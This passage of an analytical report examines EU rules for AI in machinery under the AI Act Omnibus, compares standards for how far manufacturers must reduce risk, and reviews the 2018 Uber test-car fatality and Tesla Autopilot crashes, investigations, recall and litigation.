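It is less clear how much work the move saves. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle avoid a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. But for products in Section A, the AI Act already makes its requirements part of the assessment under the product law. Article 9(10) also lets providers combine their AI risk management with procedures they follow under other European laws. One recital of the Omnibus says that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", while another says that the Act might overlap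 with the Machinery Regulation.

The Commission did not estimate the saving in a separate impact assessment either. It published a supporting analysis for the Omnibus, but according to the British memorandum, the original proposal did not include the changes to machinery.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues in Social Europe that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but ETUC says standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. It wants the Commission to set a clear timetable, involve trade unions and act well before August 2028. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, calls the result a "major regulatory gap" and blames industrial lobbying.

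Most of the delay comes from the Omnibus's general postponement, not from the move to Section B. Under the original AI Act, the requirements for high-risk products would have applied from August 2027. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for every product under Section A. If the delegated acts arrive on time, machinery will get its AI requirements on the same date as if it had stayed in Section A.

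The move adds a risk that the postponement alone would not have. In Section A, the requirements would have applied automatically in August 2028. Now they depend on the Commission writing suitable rules in time and on neither the Parliament nor the Council objecting. If the delegated acts are late, no binding rules will replace those requirements for machinery. ETUC is right that nobody yet knows exactly how the transferred requirements will be worded.

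From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will limit self-evolving behaviour and require decision records, so ETUC goes too far when it states that the Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. But some important protections are missing. For learned components, the Regulation has no rule like Article 9(8) of the AI Act, which requires providers to test a system against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined beforehand. Under such a rule, a maker of forklift brakes would have to decide what miss rate is acceptable before testing, and could not choose a threshold that the finished product happened to meet.

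industriAll Europe also complains that the 2023 negotiations cut the number of categories that need independent assessment from 25 to six. The final list still has 25 categories, but only six always require an outside body. Compared with the directive still in force, this is an increase, because Directive 2006/42/EC allows manufacturers to assess any listed machine themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

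An AI system in a machine can be high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product. The Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, convenience or performance do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

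ETUC fears that narrowing the wording further could exclude AI-supported braking. The present wording seems to cover the forklift's brake, since its purpose is to prevent collisions. But a manufacturer might market the brake as driver assistance and argue that its failure endangers no one. The manufacturer would say that the driver is responsible for braking and is no worse off than in a truck without the system. This argument is weak if drivers have come to rely on the system and watch the aisle less carefully. The outcome depends on whether authorities compare a failed brake with a working one or with no automatic brake.

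The forklift could fall outside the requirements for another reason. Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk only if the product also belongs to a category that needs third-party assessment. According to the British memorandum, this includes categories where manufacturers can avoid the assessment by following a standard, but not machines outside Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. If a frozen model is not "self-evolving", an ordinary forklift with a built-in AI brake is outside the annex, and the future AI requirements will not apply to it. For ETUC's example, the meaning of "self-evolving", which is undefined, may matter more than the new definition of a safety component.

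### How far a manufacturer must reduce a risk

The three laws also leave room for disagreement about when a manufacturer or employer has done enough. The requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the machine must instead come as close to it as possible. For example, errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. If failing to detect a person counts as such an error, no learned detector can meet this objective completely, and its manufacturer has to show that nothing available would come closer.

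Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The wording in the Commission's 2021 draft was "as far as possible". A third standard, common in British safety law, requires measures that are reasonably practicable, which means a company may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit test is more lenient because it lets the company refuse any measure that costs more than it saves.

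A hypothetical manufacturer is considering three improvements for 1,000 forklifts and values each serious injury prevented at €1 million.

| Improvement | Total cost | Serious injuries prevented | Cost-benefit test | Reasonably practicable | Technically feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic speed limit in shared aisles | €0.5 million | 2 | Required | Required | Required |
| Laser scanner alongside the camera | €3 million | 1 | Not required | Probably required | Required |
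| Several additional detection systems | €20 million | 0.2 | Not required | Not required | Required |

The scanner costs three times as much as the harm it prevents, which most people would probably not call grossly disproportionate. The additional detection systems cost a hundred times as much.

In this example, the Machinery Regulation's "as far as possible" would give the same results as the AI Act's "technically feasible". The phrases differ more in scope, because the AI Act's covers only design and development, while providers add other control measures "where appropriate". Neither phrase requires a truck so slow that it is useless, and the Machinery Regulation requires machines to be fit for their function.

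*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) interprets Article 9(5) as a requirement to reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. There are good arguments for taking cost into account. The legislators dropped the phrase "as far as possible", wanted the AI Act to support innovation, and required an acceptable level of risk instead of the lowest achievable one. Article 9(3) also limits the duty to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate.

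The wording of the design step counts against Teichmann's interpretation. Article 9 does not use the phrase "reasonably practicable", and "technically feasible" does not normally mean affordable. During the negotiations, the Parliament proposed an explicit reasonableness test for Article 9(5), but the final text does not include it. The interpretation fits better with judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable than with the duty to improve the design.

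Cost also matters under the other two laws, though how much is uncertain. Under a recital of Directive 2006/42/EC, manufacturers should take account of economic as well as technical requirements in applying its rules. The Framework Directive's recitals state that safety at work should not be subordinate to purely economic considerations. Even so, in *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's challenge to the British rule that employers must ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court found only that the Commission had failed to prove a breach, so the judgment did not settle how much weight employers may give to cost.

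The Commission will face this disagreement when it writes the delegated acts. If it copies Article 9(5) into Annex III, the camera on a forklift could have to meet a different standard of risk reduction from the brakes it controls. Keeping the Machinery Regulation's "as far as possible" standard for both would avoid this and probably protect workers better.

Learned components also make cost-based tests harder to apply. In the example, the laser scanner's benefit depends on how many people the camera misses, which the manufacturer may not know. Without that figure, the manufacturer cannot show that the scanner costs too much for the injuries it would prevent. Under a test of technical feasibility, the manufacturer would have to fit the scanner anyway.

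## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The person behind the wheel did not brake in time, unlike the forklift driver in ETUC's example, who braked when the truck's AI failed to recognise a colleague.

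The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Uber's software did all the driving, on routes the company had mapped in advance. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

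### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Predicted path | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detected her; speed 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and next lane by turns | No reaction to her |
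| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No reaction to her |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No reaction to her |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Software recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounded; software planned a gentle slowdown |
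| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez began to steer; speed 63 km/h |

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new, stationary object. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

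Developers of learned perception systems have to expect wrong labels. Uber's software discarded an object's history after each new label, which was an ordinary design decision. Keeping the history would have shown an object moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever the object was. Uber later changed this rule and added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians. In the company's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash, though by then its engineers knew exactly what had gone wrong.

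Uber designed its software to avoid violent braking for false alarms. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and the braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It did not warn the operator when this second began. Afterwards it braked hard only if that would still prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe.

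Without these limits, the car might have stopped before reaching Herzberg or hit her at low speed. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at a logged speed of 19.3 m/s. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of v² / (2 × d), or about 8.4 m/s². Police tests showed that the car could manage 9 m/s² on that road, so immediate full braking could in theory have stopped it just in time. However, brakes take a moment to reach full force, so a slow impact is more likely.

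Removing the one-second delay alone would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to only about 50 or 55 km/h, and removing the other limits alone would have reduced it to about 58 km/h. Uber later removed the delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe.

### The protective measures in order of rank

| Rank | Measure | On the night of the crash |
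|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Low speed | Uber allowed up to 72 km/h, including after dark |
| Safeguard | Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving |
| Safeguard | Uber's own emergency braking | Limited and delayed |
| Organisational | Volvo's collision warning | Off whenever Uber's software was driving |
| Organisational | Uber's audible alert | Sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
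| Organisational | Operator watching the road | Looking down until about a second before impact |
| Organisational | Second operator | Uber had withdrawn this role in autumn 2017 |
| Organisational | Phone ban, backed by camera footage | Vasquez broke the ban; supervisors rarely checked the footage |
| Organisational | Signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk | In place, but Herzberg crossed elsewhere |

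The warnings count as organisational because they do nothing unless somebody responds.

A lower speed would have helped even if the car had not recognised the pedestrian. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from that speed and about 29 metres from 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed Uber had allowed in Tempe.

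The road relied on four signs in the central reservation to forbid pedestrians to cross, but the reservation also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. After the crash, the city added more signs and replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on, which discourages even people who ignore signs from crossing.

### What Volvo's brakes might have done

Volvo had fitted the car with a warning system and automatic braking that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. According to the NTSB, Volvo and Uber considered these incompatible with Uber's software because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority in which circumstances. Nine months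 after the crash, both systems were running together. Keeping Volvo's automatic braking on was therefore practicable, although it would probably have delayed the tests.

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car slowed enough in 17 variations for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

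These results are probably optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and modelled Herzberg as walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The 20 variations were not a random sample, so the result does not mean she would have had an 85% chance of survival. The car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph (69 km/h), the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was designed to work. That function could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph (45 km/h), which would have left the car travelling at about 25 km/h rather than less than 16 km/h.

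Independent tests suggest that the disabled system would likely have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. Thatcham Research, in Britain, drove the same model of car at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed track. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, found that another Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 60 km/h.

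### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made recording easier. This allowed the company to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

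The second operator's main task was to record events, so having two operators did not provide a full second layer of protection. But the second operator could still have noticed Herzberg, and would have made it much harder for a colleague to watch television. Removing the second operator also gave the remaining one a reason to look away from the road, because she now had to use the tablet.

Uber's rules required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They also banned phones, and using one while operating a vehicle could lead to dismissal. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked camera footage caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber told the NTSB that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a violation, so other violations may well have gone unnoticed. Investigators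 found no sign that anybody had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. By February 2018, Uber had good evidence that the ban was not enough, yet it kept relying on a single operator in each car.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring when an automated system usually works. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On the night of the crash, her account streamed a television show for the whole journey. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same street on an earlier lap, without incident.

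The driver of an ordinary car who looks away for that long will probably drift out of the lane and get a fright. Uber's software kept the car in its lane, so Vasquez got no such warning. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so making the automation more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice when it does fail.

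In a hypothetical example, the software mishandles 1 dangerous situation in 1,000, and the operator misses 10% of those failures, which leaves 1 accident in 10,000 situations. If engineers make the software ten times better, but the operator relaxes and now misses half of its failures, there is 1 accident in 20,000, so the combined system is only twice as safe.

If an emergency had come at a random moment while the car was moving, Vasquez would have been looking down about one time in three. This is a rough guide to how often she would have failed to respond, because she might have looked up in time, or missed a hazard while watching the road. But it is far above the 0.1 probability of failing to respond normally assumed for a trained plant operator.

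The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. In a police test at the site, an officer driving at 8 km/h could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. That shows the street was bright enough to see someone, but the officer knew that somebody would be there. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2* reports that the Tempe police also concluded that the collision was avoidable.

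Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. She had more than an instant, but her task was harder than an ordinary driver's. The software normally slowed for obstacles by itself, so even an attentive operator might have waited a moment to see whether it would. She also had no signal that the software was withholding braking.

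Complacency may not be the whole explanation. Vasquez set up her phone before setting off, and the show started before the car reached the public road. That looks more like a deliberate breach of the rules than attention fading during a dull task. The NTSB infers from her behaviour that her long distraction was a typical effect of complacency. This is plausible, because few people would plan to watch television while steering a car themselves. In either case, she was least likely to be watching the road when the software had worked well for a long time.

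After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also fitted a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The chime still depends on the driver responding, but with the reports, supervisors no longer have to discover inattention by chance.

### Did the organisation cause the technical failures?

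Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, argues that accidents arise from the whole system of equipment, people and institutions, and that reliable components do not make a system safe. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI, including that "operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs". On this view, the disabled brakes and the distracted operator both resulted from how Uber ran its tests.

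Leveson traces most serious software accidents to flawed requirements rather than coding errors, and the technical record of the Uber crash fits this view well. The car logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then followed its rules. Uber's requirements left out people who cross away from a crosswalk, even though its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators regularly met such pedestrians, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them.

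Dobbe discusses the Tempe crash and argues that stricter procedures for operators are not enough. He recommends three of Leveson's design principles, and Uber's car fell short on all of them:

- **Redundant paths**, so that a single error cannot prevent a safe outcome. Uber had switched off Volvo's brakes and withdrawn the second operator.
- **Incremental control**, which gives the operator time and feedback. The only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.
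- **Error tolerance**, which lets operators notice and correct their mistakes before they cause harm. Nothing reacted when Vasquez looked away.

The official finding at first seems to contradict Leveson. The NTSB gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency only as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

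The detailed findings are much closer to Leveson's view. Uber's test division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, used the term "automation complacency" for the company too, because it dropped the second operator when the tests were going well. That decision is a clear example of another of Leveson's lessons, that systems tend to drift towards higher risk.

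None of the six recommendations is about how an individual operator should behave:

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Federal road-safety regulator | Require safety self-assessments from companies that test self-driving cars |
| Federal road-safety regulator | Evaluate those assessments, including how companies monitor operators |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crash risks and inattentive operators |
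| Arizona | Have experts review applications before granting a permit |
| Association of state motor-vehicle authorities | Urge other states to do the same |
| Uber's test division | Finish setting up a safety management system |

The list does not mention automatic braking either, perhaps because Uber had already turned Volvo's system back on. Uber expected to complete the safety management system by 2024, but in 2020 it announced the sale of the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, as BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports.

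Arizona's rules also relied heavily on the operator. Under an order issued 17 days before the crash, companies that tested cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing that the cars could bring themselves to a reasonably safe state after a failure. Uber did not have to do so because its cars carried an operator.

Stanton and Salmon's *Actor Map and AcciMap* also looks beyond the driver and the pedestrian to decisions elsewhere in the system without which the collision would not have happened. Such accounts explain better than the probable cause does why the safeguards were missing. But they are hard to test, because investigators who know that somebody died will find gaps in almost any company's management. Dobbe warns that hindsight distorts judgments about operators, and it can distort judgments about companies too.

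Leveson's argument is also consistent with the order of the hierarchy. Even when an organisation causes a technical failure, organisational measures may not be the best protection against it. Volvo's automatic braking, had it been on, would probably have helped Herzberg even with the same managers and the same distracted operator. A better safety department could have saved her mainly by insisting on that braking system, a lower speed or a second operator. But the hierarchy includes no way to make a company follow it, and Uber had nobody whose main job was to object when it removed a safeguard.

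### The legal outcome

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case against Uber to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had worked with the company on a public safety campaign. In March 2019, Yavapai's chief prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no further explanation. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

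Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. The Arizona State Law Journal explains that the offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

The only person convicted was the one with the least power to change the car. She might have prevented the crash by putting her phone away, but she could not turn on Volvo's automatic emergency braking while the software was driving, rewrite the rule that delayed braking, or bring back the second operator.

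## Tesla Autopilot and the limits of instructions to drivers

Rafaela Vasquez was a trained employee who supervised a test car. Tesla gives much the same task to its customers. Its Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes this as Level 2 automation.

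Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, states that the driver is responsible for operating the car and must keep hands on the wheel, pay attention, and steer or brake as needed. It describes Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways, which have no crossing traffic.

Drivers could nevertheless switch Autopilot on elsewhere, including on two-lane county roads, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The owner's manual was also less strict than the filing, limiting Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads", but many American highways are rural roads with junctions. A driver could follow that instruction and still be outside the operating domain, the conditions Tesla had designed the system for.

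### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h), as it did on roads other than highways. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h). He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

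McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or 11 seconds away at his speed. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning about them. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding its speed limit. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact. Both messages were of little use to McGee while he was looking at the floor.

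McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs, and that watching the road was his job. The parties disputed whether he had read the manual, but he knew its most important instruction. He also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. "I trusted the technology too much," he told the jury (Fortune, 2025). A clearer warning might have corrected his belief about parked vehicles, but it would have added little to what he already knew about his duty to watch the road.

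### Ranking the measures

The table ranks six possible measures by what a person must do for them to work once the danger is present.

| Measure | What a person must do in danger | Type | Tesla's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction to the operating domain | Nothing, because Autosteer does not engage there | Technical | None by type of road, before or after the 2023 recall |
| Lockout after misuse | Nothing while the lockout lasts | Technical, but only after repeated misuse | In 2019, until the driver parked; since the recall, also for a week |
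| Camera monitoring | Heed the alert | Organisational | Missing from McGee's car; by the recall, in use in cars with a cabin camera |
| Steering-wheel sensing | Heed the alert | Organisational | In use by 2019 |
| Visual and audible alerts | Notice them and look up | Organisational | In use by 2019; more prominent since the recall |
| Warnings in the manual and on the screen | Remember and obey them | Organisational | In use by 2019 |

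A steering-wheel sensor measures the turning force the driver's hands apply. It can show that somebody is holding the wheel but not where they are looking, and AgriNews (2023) reports that some drivers found Tesla's system easy to fool. A camera comes closer to measuring attention. Both lead to an alert, and the driver still has to respond in time. If an alert came ten seconds after the driver looked away, a car travelling at 100 km/h would already have covered 280 metres, nearly the whole distance from which McGee could have seen the junction.

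**Lockouts.** McGee's car had forced him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, events that drivers call strikeouts. He often ended the lockout within a few seconds by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, then carried on with Autopilot. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

The recall added a one-week Autopilot suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, thought this would probably have prevented the crash. McGee had 23 strikeouts in 13 weeks. At that rate, he would have reached five in just under three weeks and then lost Autopilot for one. If the suspensions did not change his habits, he would have been locked out about a quarter of the time, or a little over a third if the limit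 was three. Cummings's estimate is therefore plausible mainly if suspensions also teach drivers to pay attention.

Restricting Autosteer to its operating domain ranks highest because it does not depend on the driver's attention or memory. It removes only the danger that the automation adds outside that domain, since the driver still has to drive the car there. It also does not help when a driver stops watching the road on a highway where Autosteer is allowed.

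After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers limit their Level 2 systems to the conditions for which they were designed and find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. Tesla did not respond, according to the District Court. In the Florida case, Tesla argued that at Level 2 the driver determines when it is appropriate to use the system, and that the road-safety regulator had rejected the NTSB's recommendations.

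Tesla could probably have introduced the restriction without much new technology. McGee's car already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so it had some way to distinguish them from other roads. General Motors' Super Cruise, a rival Level 2 system on sale since 2017, works only on roads the company has mapped and uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. This makes it less convenient, because drivers can't use it for all or part of many journeys. Super Cruise shows that the restriction was feasible, but not how many crashes it prevents.

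### What investigation EA22-002 found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, also investigated the fatal 2016 crash but closed that inquiry without seeking a recall, as AgriNews reports. It opened a new inquiry in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles, and widened it in June 2022 as EA22-002. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, set 489 aside and sorted the other 467 into three groups, shown in the first three rows below (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). The full breakdown is in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

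| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None listed |
| Driver turned off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on | 111 | None listed |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
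| Full Self-Driving Beta, a more advanced Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | None listed |

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19 of those 59. In 82% of the 135 incidents with records of the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In July 2023, for instance, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural road in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash. A restriction to controlled-access highways should have prevented Autosteer from engaging on that road.

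The drivers in these crashes had nevertheless passed Tesla's engagement checks, which relied on steering-wheel sensing. Drivers could therefore pass the checks without watching the road.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely. It also compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems and found that Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

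The agency concluded that the mismatch had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Foreseeable misuse is use that a maker does not intend but can predict from how people usually behave. Under ISO 12100, machine designers must allow for it. Automation complacency, which the NTSB also saw in Uber's operator, is an example.

The other two groups show that attention is not the only problem. A car that loses grip on a wet road leaves its lane almost at once, so even an alert driver may be unable to regain control. A better measure would treat weather as part of the operating domain and keep Autosteer off, or slow the car, when the road is slippery.

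These figures do not show how often drivers are inattentive on ordinary trips, because NHTSA studied crashes and so did not count drivers who looked up in time to avoid one. Measuring Autopilot's effect on attention would require filming the same drivers with and without it, on similar roads. In the Florida case, the two sides disagreed about whether Autopilot makes phone use at the wheel more common.

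### The recall of two million cars

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car with Autosteer it had made for the American market. Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. The remedy was a software update, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides into five parts.

| Problem | Change | What the change relies on |
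|---|---|---|
| Driver does not notice that Autosteer is off | Optional setting in which an override also turns off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Driver choosing the setting and reacting to the slowdown |
| Use away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | Driver heeding the alert |
| Inattention just after switching on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Driver heeding the alert |
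| Continued inattention | One-week suspension after repeated strikeouts | Nothing further during the suspension |
| Alerts that are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | Driver noticing the alert |

Four of the five changes still rely on the driver. The recall did not restrict Autosteer to the roads for which Tesla had designed it, although misuse on other roads was one of the problems it addressed.

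NHTSA closed EA22-002 and opened a new inquiry on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved loss of grip and five followed an accidental override. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Owners had to choose the optional setting themselves and could switch it off while driving.

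The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the update could be an improvement on the earlier rate. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same three groups, or 18 a month, compared with between four and five a month after the update. But this comparison is unreliable, because the later count was preliminary and cars received the update at different times. A reliable comparison would also need the distance driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply week by week.

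By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few mechanical recalls could reach so many cars without a workshop visit. The figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention after the update. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion to its inquiry into the remedy.

### Benavides v. Tesla

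In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for the Key Largo crash. It assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, according to Fintool. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately.

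Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, and the plaintiffs filed their answer in September. In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

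Tesla blames McGee's recklessness, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). The facts partly support this argument. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He was also pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that disabling Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from doing so, and that his phone might have distracted him in any car. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

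The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla's appeal. According to the brief, the plaintiffs wanted three features that the car lacked: a restriction on where Autopilot works, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief argues that these were not standard in 2019, that buyers would not have expected them, and that the extra braking might have caused rear-end collisions. It warns that companies will add fewer safety features if juries punish them for adding one without adding others.

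The point about braking is reasonable, because false alarms have drawbacks. The point about industry custom is weaker for the other two features, since Super Cruise already had both. Few cars offered Super Cruise in 2019, but a manufacturer that ranks its safety measures properly has to consider what is practicable, not only what its competitors usually do. Tesla also had unusually good evidence about this driver. Its system had recorded 23 strikeouts, but the company had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

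Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that an earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. But the victims in the Florida case, Benavides Leon and Angulo, were bystanders who had never accepted Tesla's terms or seen its warnings. Instructions to the driver protected them only if the driver complied, whereas a software restriction would have covered them too.

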